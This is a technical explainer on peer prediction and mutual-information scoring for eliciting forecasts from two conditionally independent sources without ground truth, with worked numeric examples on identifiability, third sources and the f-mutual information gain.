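# Eliciting expertise by maximizing mutual information between conditionally independent sources

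## Learning the truth from two sources without an answer key

Information elicitation without verification is the study of how to get accurate judgements on questions whose answers nobody can check at the time. A journal editor who wants referees to read a paper carefully faces this problem, as does an engineer training a classifier on unlabelled records. One family of methods compares two sources of information and treats what they have in common as evidence about the ground truth. A source can be a person, a model, a set of recorded features or a measurement. The ground truth, written Y below, is the correct answer to a task, which the designer of the scheme cannot see when scoring.

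Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, give the example of an investor who wants to forecast whether a startup will succeed. For each startup, the investor has features, such as its products and target customers, and amateur investors' answers to a survey. One predictor turns the features into a forecast, meaning a probability for each possible value of Y (say 73% success and 27% failure). Another turns the survey answers into a forecast, perhaps by a weighted average. With many past outcomes, the investor could check which predictors did well. But in a new industry, few companies have succeeded or failed yet, and a predictor fitted to so few outcomes will probably overfit.

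A buyer of forecasts faces a similar difficulty if they must pay before the outcome is known, because they have nothing to check the forecasts against. Kong and Schoenebeck treat the two cases as one problem. If a rule can score a pair of predictors without using Y, the investor can use the score to choose between predictors, and the buyer can use it as the forecasters' pay.

### Independence given the truth

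Such a rule needs an assumption about how the sources relate to Y, usually conditional independence, meaning that once Y is known, one source's report gives no further information about the other's. Suppose each source is right on 80% of the companies that later succeed. Under conditional independence, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them. If both were right on 75%, the assumption would be false, because the two sources would mostly be making their mistakes on the same companies.

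The method works because reports that are independent given Y are still related through Y. It can go wrong when they are also related through something else. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, both the features and the survey reflect the sex of the chief executive, which they assume has no bearing on success. The designer can remove that information from one of the sources. But if the sources are two sexist forecasters, the designer can't do this, and the scheme will pay them for reports that reflect their shared prejudice.

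### Two sources that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose the correct answer to a task, Y, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Sources A and B each report 0 or 1, and each is right 80% of the time, independently given Y. They agree on 68% of tasks, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If each guessed by tossing a coin, they would agree on 50%.

| A's report | B's report | Share of tasks | Share if the reports were unrelated |
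|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 34% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 25% |

Mutual information measures how far the third column departs from the fourth. Shannon's version averages the logarithm of the ratio between them, which gives 0.68 × log₂(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 × log₂(0.16/0.25) = 0.096 bits, or 0.066 nats with natural logarithms. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) gives the general formula for independent runs of one worker on the same task. Two reports with error rate e disagree with probability 2e(1−e), and their mutual information is log 2 − h(2e(1−e)), where h(p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability p.

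The two reports share little information even though both sources are fairly good. Each report carries log 2 − h(0.2) = 0.193 nats about Y, almost three times what the reports share with each other, because both reports are noisy. A designer should therefore expect low scores even from competent sources.

Both sources report 1 on 34% of tasks, and on 32% of tasks they do so correctly, so when the investor sees two reports of 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.32/0.34 = 0.941. Kong and Schoenebeck's rule for combining forecasts gives the same answer and works for forecasts of any kind. It multiplies the two sources' probabilities for each value of Y, divides by the prior probability of that value so that the prior isn't counted twice, and rescales. For Y = 1 this gives 0.8 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.28, for Y = 0 it gives 0.2 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.08, and 1.28/1.36 = 0.941. When the sources disagree, their evidence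 cancels and the probability that Y is 1 returns to 50%. The investor's best guess is still right on only 80% of tasks overall, but the second source shows which guesses are more reliable.

All of this assumed that the 80% was known, but it can't be inferred from agreement on 68% of tasks. A source that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 72.5% of the time would also agree on 68%, as would a perfect source and one that is right 68% of the time. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge this problem in general, noting that the sources are also conditionally independent if either one is taken as the truth. They expect a unique answer, up to a renaming of the labels, mainly where the sources can take many values and Y only a few.

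### Garbling and honest forecasts

A reporter garbles a report by altering or blurring it without drawing on new information. If A replaces half of its answers with coin tosses, its accuracy falls to 65%, its agreement with B falls to 59%, and the mutual information between their reports falls from 0.096 bits to 0.023. Garbling either report can never raise their mutual information. This theorem, the data processing inequality, also explains why A and B share less information with each other than either shares with Y. Under conditional independence, B's report is a garbled copy of Y, so A's report can't share more information with it than with Y, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

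Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, used the data processing inequality to decide how to pay people for their reports. Any reporting strategy, including lying, processes what the reporter observed, so it cannot increase the mutual information with someone else's report. If the pay equals that mutual information, no strategy earns more than telling the truth, whatever the other person does.

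Shannon's measure is one of many that would work. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) requires only that garbling never raises the measure and that the measure is zero for unrelated reports. Both conditions hold for the f-mutual information family, whose members apply a convex function f to the ratios between the two columns of the table and then average the results. The family includes Shannon's measure and total variation, which adds up the absolute gaps between the columns (4 × 0.09 = 0.36 here). Aznag and colleagues point out that no estimate from a finite number of tasks equals Shannon's measure on average, so a scheme that bases payments on Shannon's measure can only approximate the guarantee.

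A proper scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and reporting their true belief maximizes their expected score. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of that probability. A forecaster who believes that success has an 80% chance and reports 80% expects a score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.500. Reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score to −0.545, and reporting 50% lowers it to −0.693. The difference between −0.500 and −0.693 is 0.193, which is again the information (in nats) that an 80% source holds about Y. The two match because Shannon's mutual information is the average gain in logarithmic score from seeing a report, compared with forecasting from the prior.

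### Why paying for agreement fails

Good sources tend to agree, but paying them for agreement rewards them even more for always giving the same answer. A and B match on 68% of tasks when they work honestly, and would match on all of them if both always answered 1. Kong and Schoenebeck call this reward scheme naive agreement. It fails for training too, because optimizing a pair of predictors for agreement will produce two that forecast success for every company.

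Even a reporter who has done the work may earn more by misreporting the result. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer had a good one with probability 0.54. If this buyer is paid for matching the next buyer's report, they will report a good experience.

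Miller and colleagues' remedy is to use the report as evidence to forecast the next buyer's experience, then apply a proper scoring rule to that forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest report now scores −0.69 on average and the dishonest one −0.75. But the designer must know the probabilities in advance.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out what rewarding people for matching answers elicits. Their example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognizes a woodcock may well type "bird", because the other player may not know woodcocks. Waggoner and Chen proved that, in general, rewarding matches can reliably elicit common knowledge, which is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. They also proved that no scheme without an answer key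 can guarantee more unless it restricts how the players' information is related, for example by assuming conditional independence.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used many tasks to remove the reward for blind agreement. Answers to a single task can't show whether two reporters agree because they both examined it or because they both always give the same answer, but answers to several tasks can. The scheme therefore rewards agreement on the same task and subtracts the agreement expected regardless of the task, estimated from the reporters' answers to different tasks.

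In the 80% example, A's answer on one task matches B's answer on a different task half the time, so honest reports earn 68 − 50 = 18 points. Two constant sources earn 100 − 100 = 0. If A answers half its tasks by coin toss, it earns 59 − 50 = 9. The subtraction also gives the disappointed buyer a reason to report honestly. Only 35% of experiences are bad across all products, so an honest bad report matches with probability 0.46 against a baseline of 0.35 and earns about 11 points. A false good report matches with probability 0.54 against a baseline of 0.65, so it loses about 11 points.

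A and B still earn 18 points if they both swap the labels, reporting 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. Kong and Schoenebeck proved in 2016 that a scheme with no prior knowledge of the reporters' information cannot reward truthful reports strictly more than such a relabelling. The subtraction also fails to cancel the gain from a shared pattern that varies from task to task. Two reporters who see the same task numbers could answer 1 on odd tasks and 0 on even ones. They would match on every shared task and on about half of the mismatched pairs, scoring roughly 50 points, far more than they would by working honestly. The standard model, which Aznag and colleagues use, excludes this by assuming that each reporter follows one strategy on all tasks. Shuffling the tasks makes that assumption more plausible, but doesn't help if both reporters consult the same language model.

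### How the learning and payment problems came together

Machine learning and economics reached these ideas separately. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton trained small neural networks without giving them the correct outputs. Each network saw a different patch of a pair of stereo images, and training pushed neighbouring networks towards outputs that agreed. The networks learned to compute depth, the one property the patches had in common. A follow-up by Becker and Hinton, *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explains that simply minimizing the difference between outputs usually makes each network produce the same constant. They instead rewarded agreement relative to how much the outputs varied. Under suitable assumptions about the noise, this measure equals the mutual information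 between the underlying signal and the average of the two outputs.

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) gave the two-source idea its best-known form in machine learning. It uses two views of a web page, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. In co-training, a predictor for each view is trained on labels that the other assigns to unlabelled pages. Blum and Mitchell stated the conditional independence assumption formally. They thought it somewhat plausible for web pages, since the author of a link is usually not the author of the page. But they remarked that their theorem made the assumption look less plausible, because it implied that a slight initial hint plus unlabelled data would be enough to learn the labels, which seems too good to be true. They also noticed that two predictors agree perfectly if both label every page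 positive or both label every page negative.

In economics, Miller and colleagues' 2005 paper in *Management Science* gave the field the name peer prediction, which means paying a reporter by comparing their report with other people's. Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction covered questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to questions with more than two. The same year, Kong and Schoenebeck showed that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment was a form of total-variation mutual information.

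Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper connected the two lines of work. It extended the comparison of same-task and different-task agreement from plain answers to forecasts. The expected score is highest when both predictors report the correct probabilities of Y given what they see. Under conditional independence, this maximum equals the mutual information between the two sources. The same score can be used to train two classifiers or to pay two forecasters. Kong and Schoenebeck did not investigate how much data or computation the training would need.

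## Choosing two sources and working out what they share

A score based on mutual information is highest when two predictors forecast a variable that makes the sources independent once it is known. Y is such a variable if the designer has chosen the sources well, but other variables usually qualify too, and the score is no higher for Y than for them. The designer therefore has to pick sources that share as little as possible apart from Y, then use enough outside information to distinguish Y from the other variables that still qualify.

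### Other variables that explain the overlap

Kong and Schoenebeck call a variable Z a solution if the two sources are independent given Z. When both the features and the survey reflect the sex of the chief executive, success alone is not a solution, but success and sex together may be. They therefore suggest either removing that information from one source or redefining Y to include the executive's sex.

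Redefining Y makes the assumption true, but Y then has four values, such as "succeeds and is run by a woman", and the investor must add up the forecasts for the two that involve success. The score also still includes what the sources share about sex, so two predictors that could tell men from women and nothing else would get a positive score. Removing the information about sex avoids both problems, and the designer need only remove it from one source, because the sources can't share information that only one of them contains.

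Y is still not the only solution after this repair, because each source is itself a solution. Given A's report, that report is a constant, so it is independent of B's. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that every solution corresponds to a pair of predictors with the maximum score. In the 80% example, the predictors could forecast B's report instead of the truth. B's predictor would put 100% on whatever B reported, and A's would put 68% on the answer that A reported. This pair scores the same as two honest forecasts of 80%.

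The same thing happens when a designer trains a classifier on labels from a careless annotator. Source A is each item's features and source B is the annotator's label. The designer wants a predictor of the correct label, but a predictor of the annotator's label, mistakes included, scores just as high. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude that ruling out the second predictor requires side information, such as a restricted class of predictors that contains only the right one.

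### Four explanations of the same reports

Suppose that 0 and 1 are equally common, and that A is right with probability p and B with probability q, whichever answer is correct. They agree with probability ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1). If they agree on 68% of tasks, we can infer only that (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0.36. If both sources beat chance, either one's accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 100%, since an accuracy below 68% would require the other's to exceed 100%.

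If 0 and 1 need not be equally common, even more explanations fit. Each row below reproduces the reports in the 80% example exactly.

| Tasks where Y is 1 | A's accuracy when Y is 1 / 0 | B's accuracy when Y is 1 / 0 | Chance that Y is 1 after two reports of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% / 90% | 72.5% / 72.5% | 96% |
| 50% | 100% / 100% | 68% / 68% | 100% |
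| 26.5% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 68% | 78% |

In the last row, success is fairly rare, and both sources recognize every success but also report success for about a third of the failures. An investor who sees two favourable reports should be much less confident in that case than in the others. In *On the Geometry of Bayesian Graphical Models with Hidden Variables*, Settimi and Smith (2013) count five unknowns in the model (how common 1 is, and two accuracies for each source) but only three independent numbers in the reports, which leaves a two-dimensional family of explanations.

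Kong and Schoenebeck exclude such cases with two conditions on the prior, meaning the joint distribution of Y and both sources. A prior is well-defined if only one set of forecasts, up to renaming the labels, fits the joint distribution of the two sources. It is stable if fixing one source's forecasts and the frequency of each label determines the other source's forecasts. The 80% example is stable but not well-defined. Fixing A's forecasts and the 50% base rate determines B's 80%, but if A's forecasts are not fixed, A's and B's accuracies can change together and still fit the same joint distribution.

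If stability holds, an honest forecast is the only best reply to another honest forecast. Kong and Schoenebeck need both stability and a well-defined prior to prove that two reporters earn strictly more by being honest than by doing anything else, except relabelling. This stronger result fails in the 80% example because two reporters who both forecast B's report earn as much as two honest ones.

### Why more signals are not enough

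Kong and Schoenebeck expect a unique answer when there are many signals and few labels, because the equations then far outnumber the unknowns. Suppose each of the two sources has ten possible signals and Y has two values. The joint distribution of the signals has 99 independent entries, which give 99 equations for the model's 37 unknowns.

However, most of the 99 numbers are redundant. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows how conditional independence turns a joint distribution into a product of matrices. If the joint distribution is written as a table with a row for each of A's signals and a column for each of B's, the table equals the matrix product WH. Each column of W gives the probabilities of A's signals under one label, and each row of H gives the joint probabilities of one label and each of B's signals. Replacing W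 with WQ and H with Q⁻¹H, for any invertible matrix Q, doesn't change the product. Q has one row and one column per label, so extra signals don't affect its size.

In the 80% example, W is (0.8, 0.2; 0.2, 0.8) and H is (0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.4), with semicolons separating the rows. If Q equals W, then WQ is (0.68, 0.32; 0.32, 0.68) and Q⁻¹H is (0.5, 0; 0, 0.5). These matrices describe a source A that is right 68% of the time and a source B that is always right.

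Settimi and Smith proved that when both sources have more signals than there are labels, and no probability is zero, the set of equally good explanations has dimension r(r − 1) for r labels. The dimension is two for two labels and six for three, however many signals there are. With two labels and ten signals per source, conditional independence imposes 64 constraints on the 99 numbers, which leaves 35 free numbers to determine 37 unknowns.

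Counting equations can mislead in larger models too. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) discusses a latent class model, in which a hidden category explains why the observed variables are related. The model has three categories, four binary variables and 14 parameters, and the data supply 15 numbers. But the distributions it can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

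The requirement that probabilities can't be negative limits the choice of Q. Settimi and Smith show how much choice this leaves by constructing a new label Y′ between A and Y, so that A is informative about Y only through Y′. Let π be the probability that Y is 1 when Y′ is 1, and ρ the probability that Y is 1 when Y′ is 0. The construction works for any π between A's highest forecast and 1, and any ρ between 0 and A's lowest forecast.

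In the 80% example, A's forecasts are 20% and 80%, so π can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and ρ anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If A's forecasts ranged from 2% to 98%, every such Y′ would match Y on at least 98% of tasks. If they reached 0% and 100%, Y′ would have to equal Y. The same construction applies to B.

The argument from many signals is therefore partly right. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a source with randomly drawn probabilities is more likely to meet the usual conditions for uniqueness, at least approximately, when it has more signals. But the extra signals help only if some of them make the answer nearly certain. Ten signals with forecasts between 30% and 70% leave more room for rival labels than two signals with forecasts of 5% and 95%.

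### Signals that settle the answer

Non-negative matrix factorization writes a table as the product of two matrices without negative entries. With two labels, the factorization is unique, up to renaming and rescaling, if and only if each source has, for each label, a signal that occurs only under that label (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022, *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*).

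Such signals reveal the answer for part of the data. If one of A's signals occurs only on successes, B's reports on those tasks show how B behaves when the answer is success. The designer doesn't have to know beforehand which signals are decisive. A signal from A that occurs only on successes never appears with a signal from B that occurs only on failures, so the designer can look for such pairs among the empty cells in the table. A cell may also be empty by chance, so an empty cell is useful evidence only where unrelated sources would have produced many cases.

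More is required with three or more labels. Gillis and Rajkó's necessary condition is that, for any two labels, each source has one signal that can occur under the first label but not the second, and another that can occur under the second but not the first. It is sufficient for both sources to be separable, meaning that each source has, for every label, a signal that can occur only under that label. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces separability to the analysis of hyperspectral images, where it means that each material fills at least one pixel by itself.

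Gillis and Rajkó consider separability of both factors a strong condition that most data sets don't meet. A weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", also guarantees uniqueness, but checking it is NP-hard in general, so a designer can't expect to verify it for a large table.

Decisive signals are more plausible in classification than in forecasting. Some words appear almost exclusively on one kind of web page, but hardly anything an investor can observe about a young company occurs only among companies that later succeed. So the designer in Kong and Schoenebeck's example will probably need one of the remedies below.

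### A source of known accuracy

If the designer knows that A is right 80% of the time, they can find B's accuracy, q, by solving 0.6 × (2q − 1) = 0.36, which gives 80%. If 0 and 1 may not be equally common, the designer needs A's accuracy on each answer separately. Those two accuracies and the frequency of A's reports give the frequency of each label, and the designer can then use stability to work out the rest.

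An error in the known accuracy causes an error in the accuracy worked out for the other source. If the 80% came from a test on 100 tasks, its margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so B's accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 91%.

*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) applies this approach to a classifier that correctly identified 93% of positive cases and 89% of negative ones when it was tested. Months later, its owner suspects that the data have changed and wants to check its accuracy without new labels. The paper proposes training a second classifier of a different type on the original training data and using both classifiers' old test results as uncertain starting estimates. But the old accuracies may no longer hold, which is the owner's original worry, and two classifiers trained on the same data may well make the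 same mistakes.

### A third independent source

With a third source, the designer can work out all three accuracies from rates of agreement. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this method for weak supervision, in which rough labelling rules and other noisy sources replace hand-made labels. Write each answer as +1 or −1, and let a = 2p − 1 for a source with accuracy p. If the sources are independent given Y and equally accurate on both answers, the average product of two reports, written m below, equals the product of their a's. It also equals twice their agreement rate minus one. Three pairs of sources give three equations, and their solution for A is

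|a_A| = √(m_AB × m_AC / m_BC).

Suppose source C is right 70% of the time. A and B agree on 68% of tasks, and C agrees with each of them on 62%, so the three averages are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.6 for A and for B, or 80% accuracy, and 0.4 for C, or 70%. If A were instead right 90% of the time and B 72.5%, they would still agree on 68% of tasks, but C would agree with A on 66% and with B on 59%. The agreement rate between A and B therefore can't distinguish these cases without C.

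A very weak third source adds little. If C were right only 55% of the time, it would agree with A on 53% of tasks. The formula relies on the 3-point excess over chance, but over 1,000 tasks the standard error of the agreement rate is 1.6 percentage points, about half of that excess.

The formula also fails when sources are more accurate on one answer than on the other. Suppose three sources, like those in the last row of the table above, each recognize every success and 68% of failures. Every pair agrees on 68% of tasks, so the formula estimates each source's accuracy at 80%, but the true figure is 76.5%. The designer can detect the difference only by comparing all three reports at once. All three sources report 1 on 28.9% of tasks, compared with 26% for three sources that are right 80% of the time on both answers.

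*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses three-way comparisons of this kind to estimate how common each answer is, then recovers each classifier's accuracy on each answer. Applied to the example, its equations give the correct values: 26.5% of tasks have the answer 1, and each source is right on 100% of those and 68% of the rest.

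For more than two labels, Allman and colleagues build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Three sources are almost always enough if each has at least as many signals as there are labels. If the sources can only answer yes or no, three are enough for two labels and five for three or four labels. Exceptions include cases where a source's reports are unrelated to Y.

The third source can be something other than a reporter. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) draws on the Hui-Walter method from epidemiology, which estimates the accuracy of diagnostic tests by comparing several populations. If the disease is more common in one population than in another, and the tests are equally accurate in both, the population a patient comes from acts as a third source. An investor could use two industries with different success rates the same way, as long as each source is equally accurate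 in both.

All of this requires the third source's mistakes to be independent of the other two's. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates behind them, when the labels are independent draws. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) shows that three labels are not enough if two of them are still related given the truth. Suppose C copies B. Then B and C agree on every task, and each agrees with A on 68%. The formula gives 100% accuracy for B and C and 68% for A, which are their rates of agreement with B's reports rather than with the truth.

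### Naming the labels

Even when the answer is otherwise unique, the data don't determine which label is which. If every accuracy p becomes 1 − p, all the agreement rates stay the same, so the data can't show whether the sources are right 80% of the time or 20%. Jaffe and colleagues settle this by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest using the known frequency of each label or a few labelled examples.

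Label frequency doesn't help when both labels are equally common, but labelled examples quickly provide evidence for the right naming. In the 80% example, a single labelled task on which both reports are correct favours the right naming by 16 to 1.

### How much two views should share

Contrastive learning in image recognition involves a similar choice of sources. A model learns to match two views of the same image and to tell them apart from views of other images, so it tends to keep whatever the views share. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) argued in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that the best views share everything the task needs and nothing else. This implies conditional independence, but it also requires each view to contain all the information about the label that the full image does. Sources A and B don't meet this second requirement, because each adds something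 to the other.

Tian and colleagues tested the idea on videos of handwritten digits moving across a photograph. One view was the earlier frames of a video, and the other was a later image that shared only chosen properties with them. When the views shared only the digit, a simple classifier trained on the model's output misread 16.8% of digits. When they shared the digit and the background, it misread 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background contained more information, so the model used it as a shortcut. Two predictors limited to two labels could fail in the same way, by learning the chief executive's sex instead of the company's success.

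Views can also share too little information. When Tian and colleagues cut pairs of patches from the same photograph, performance first improved and then declined as they moved the patches further apart. They also trained a system to create views that shared as little information as possible, and without labels it usually removed too much. Adding 5,000 labelled images raised the accuracy of the resulting classifier from 82.4% to 86.0% on one image format. Anyone separating two sources therefore needs a way to check that they still share information about Y.

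### A procedure for picking sources

The designer can begin by listing everything that might affect each source's reports, including how the reports are produced. For the startups, part of the list might look like this:

| What might affect the reports | Features | Survey | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the chief executive | Recorded in the company profile | Respondents see a name and photograph | Hide the name and photograph from respondents |
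| Product | Recorded in the company profile | Respondents read a description | Keep it in the source that makes better use of it |
| The company's own sales pitch | An analyst takes the figures from it | Respondents watch it | Take the figures from public filings |
| A language model's summary | An analyst uses it to fill gaps | Respondents may consult it | Keep it out of one source |

Next, the designer looks for what the two sources share other than Y. For each item that affects both sources, the designer should ask whether it would still make the reports match among companies with the same outcome. An item can do this even if it helps to predict success. For example, if the features and the survey both overrate fashionable products, they will be wrong about the same companies. Removing the product from one source reduces this shared error but also removes some information about success,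 so the designer has to weigh the two effects.

The designer then removes each overlap by deleting the shared item from one source or hiding it from one group of reporters. If neither is possible but the item is recorded, the designer can group the tasks by it and compute the score within each group. For example, among companies run by women, the sex of the chief executive is constant, so it can't add to the mutual information. Grouping has the same effect as including sex in Y, but keeps the number of labels at two. Each group must contain enough tasks for a reliable estimate.

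Deleting a field may not remove the information, since a first name or a pronoun in a biography can still reveal the executive's sex. The designer can check by training a predictor to guess the deleted item from the rest of that source. If the predictor does better than chance, the source needs more editing. Overlaps that nobody thought to list will remain, and finding them takes statistical tests.

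When two sources have passed these checks, the designer should look for a third whose mistakes have different causes. The designer should also set aside a few tasks with known answers and use them to name the labels. For the startups, the third source might be sales records from a payment company, if the features don't include those records and the survey respondents had no access to them.

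## Turning two sets of forecasts into a score

To score two sources by their mutual information, a designer must know how much more often their observations occur together than they would if the sources were unrelated. If each source has only two possible reports, the designer can estimate this ratio by counting. But an investor with 20 yes-or-no features and ten yes-or-no survey questions faces about a billion combinations, most of which will never occur. Kong and Schoenebeck show that counting is unnecessary under conditional independence, because the two forecasts for a task already contain the ratio.

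### From two forecasts to one ratio

Let x_A and x_B be what the two sources observe on a task. The ratio is

K = P(x_A, x_B) / (P(x_A) P(x_B)).

K is above 1 if the two observations occur together more often than they would by chance. Write a(y) and b(y) for the probabilities that A and B give to the answer y, and P(y) for its prior probability. Conditional independence means that

P(x_A, x_B) = Σ_y P(y) P(x_A | y) P(x_B | y).

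By Bayes' rule, P(x_A | y) equals a(y) P(x_A) / P(y), and the same holds for B. Substituting both and dividing by P(x_A) P(x_B) gives

K = Σ_y a(y) b(y) / P(y).

The probabilities of the observations cancel, so it doesn't matter how many features a startup has. In the 80% example, K is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/0.5 = 1.36 when the sources agree and (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.64 when they disagree. Direct counting gives the same values, 0.34/0.25 and 0.16/0.25.

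With two possible answers, the formula simplifies further. If a and b are the two forecasts of success and p is the base rate, then K = 1 + (a − p)(b − p)/(p(1 − p)). K is above 1 exactly when both forecasts are on the same side of the base rate, and it moves further from 1 as the forecasts move further from p.

### The gain as an algorithm

Kong and Schoenebeck's score is called the f-mutual information gain. It depends on a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the f-mutual information is the average of f(K) over unrelated pairs of observations. The score also uses the slope of f, written f′, and its convex conjugate f*, where f*(u) is the largest value that ut − f(t) can take for any t ≥ 0. The designer computes the gain as follows:

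1. For each task that both sources forecast, compute K from the two forecasts and take the reward f′(K). Average these rewards.
2. For each pair of different tasks, compute K from A's forecast on one and B's forecast on the other, and take f*(f′(K)). Average these amounts.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

For Shannon's measure, f(t) = t ln t. The reward is then 1 + ln K, and the amount to subtract is simply K.

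Two details in the published formulas can cause implementation errors. Kong and Schoenebeck's general definition applies f to 1/K, but their formulas for particular measures apply it to K, as the steps above do. The denominator they print for the second average is zero when both sources forecast the same tasks. It should be the number of pairs of different tasks, which is N(N − 1) for N shared tasks. *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this version to train image classifiers on labels from several annotators.

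Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the gain with three tasks. A's forecasts for the first outcome are 70%, 10% and 50%, and B's are 60%, 20% and 40%. With an even prior, the values of K are:

| | B on task 1 (60%) | B on task 2 (20%) | B on task 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on task 1 (70%) | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| A on task 2 (10%) | 0.84 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| A on task 3 (50%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

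The diagonal holds the same-task values. Under Shannon's measure, their rewards are 1.077, 1.392 and 1, which average 1.156. The six other values average 0.947, so the gain is 0.210 nats. Most of the gain comes from task 2, where both sources are confident and favor the same outcome. Task 3 earns only the baseline reward of 1 because A's forecast there equals the prior.

Three tasks are far too few for a reliable score. In the 80% example, the reward is 1.307 when the sources agree and 0.554 when they disagree. The expected gain is 0.066 nats, which is the mutual information between the two reports. The standard error is about 0.035 over 100 tasks, or half the expected gain, and falls to 0.011 over 1,000 tasks.

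### Constant forecasts earn nothing

Suppose both sources forecast 100% success for every company and the prior is 50%. K is then 2 for every pair of forecasts, whether for the same company or different ones, so the gain is 1 + ln 2 − 2 = −0.307 nats. If both always forecast 50%, K is always 1 and the gain is zero.

This holds for any f. Setting t = 1 in the definition of the conjugate gives f*(u) ≥ u − f(1) = u, since f(1) = 0. The amount subtracted for a pair of forecasts is therefore at least the reward the same pair would earn. If the forecasts are constant, the same-task and different-task pairs are identical, so the gain can't be positive.

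If even one source ignores its evidence, its forecasts are unrelated to the other's. Same-task pairs then have the same distribution as different-task pairs, so the expected gain is at most zero. Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) prove this in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* for any reward function, including a badly chosen one.

### Why honest forecasts score highest

Kong and Schoenebeck's central result, Theorem 4.4, concerns a designer who chooses both predictors and the prior to maximize the expected gain. If the sources are conditionally independent, honest forecasts of Y, together with its true prior, reach the maximum, which equals the f-mutual information between the sources. If the prior is also well-defined, and f′ exists and is invertible, nothing else reaches the maximum, apart from a relabelling. Without a well-defined prior, honest forecasts of another variable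 can score just as high, as the previous section explained.

The proof starts from the definition of the conjugate. Since f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t), it is at least uK − f(K). Rearranging gives

f(K) ≥ uK − f*(u)

for any reward u, with equality when u = f′(K). Now average both sides over unrelated pairs of observations. The left side becomes the f-mutual information. On the right, multiplying by K turns an average over unrelated pairs into an average over same-task pairs, because K is the ratio of their probabilities. The right side is therefore the expected same-task reward minus the expected different-task amount, which is the expected gain. Statisticians call this inequality the variational form of the f-divergence.

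No predictors can therefore have an expected gain above the f-mutual information. Honest forecasts reach this limit because the identity for K ensures that they produce the true K. Conversely, any predictors that reach the limit must produce the reward f′(K) for every pair of observations. If f′ is invertible, their forecasts must also produce the true K for every pair. The forecasts then satisfy the system of equations in the definition of a well-defined prior, which has only one solution up to relabelling.

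The theorem assumes that the designer can search over all possible predictors and knows the expected gain exactly.

### Scoring on fresh tasks

Kong and Schoenebeck describe the gain as an unbiased estimator of the f-mutual information, meaning that it is right on average for any number of tasks. This is true if the forecasts are exactly right. Shannon's measure has no unbiased estimator when the designer has only plain reports from an unknown distribution, a result that Aznag and colleagues credit to Paninski (2003). The two results are compatible because honest forecasts supply probabilities that such a designer would have to estimate.

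If the forecasts are wrong, the expected gain falls short of its maximum. Schoenebeck and Yu show that the shortfall is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the reward function used is from the ideal one. For Pearson's measure, which uses f(t) = (t − 1)², the shortfall is the average squared error in K over unrelated pairs.

The score can be much too high if the designer fits the predictors and computes the gain on the same tasks. Suppose two sources have nothing in common, but every task has unique features and a unique set of survey answers. Two flexible predictors could memorize the same arbitrary split of 100 tasks, forecasting 100% success for half of them and 0% for the rest. K is 2 when both forecasts are for the same task and averages 0.99 when they are for different tasks. The gain is 0.70 nats, ten times the gain from two honest sources in the 80% example, although the true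 mutual information is zero.

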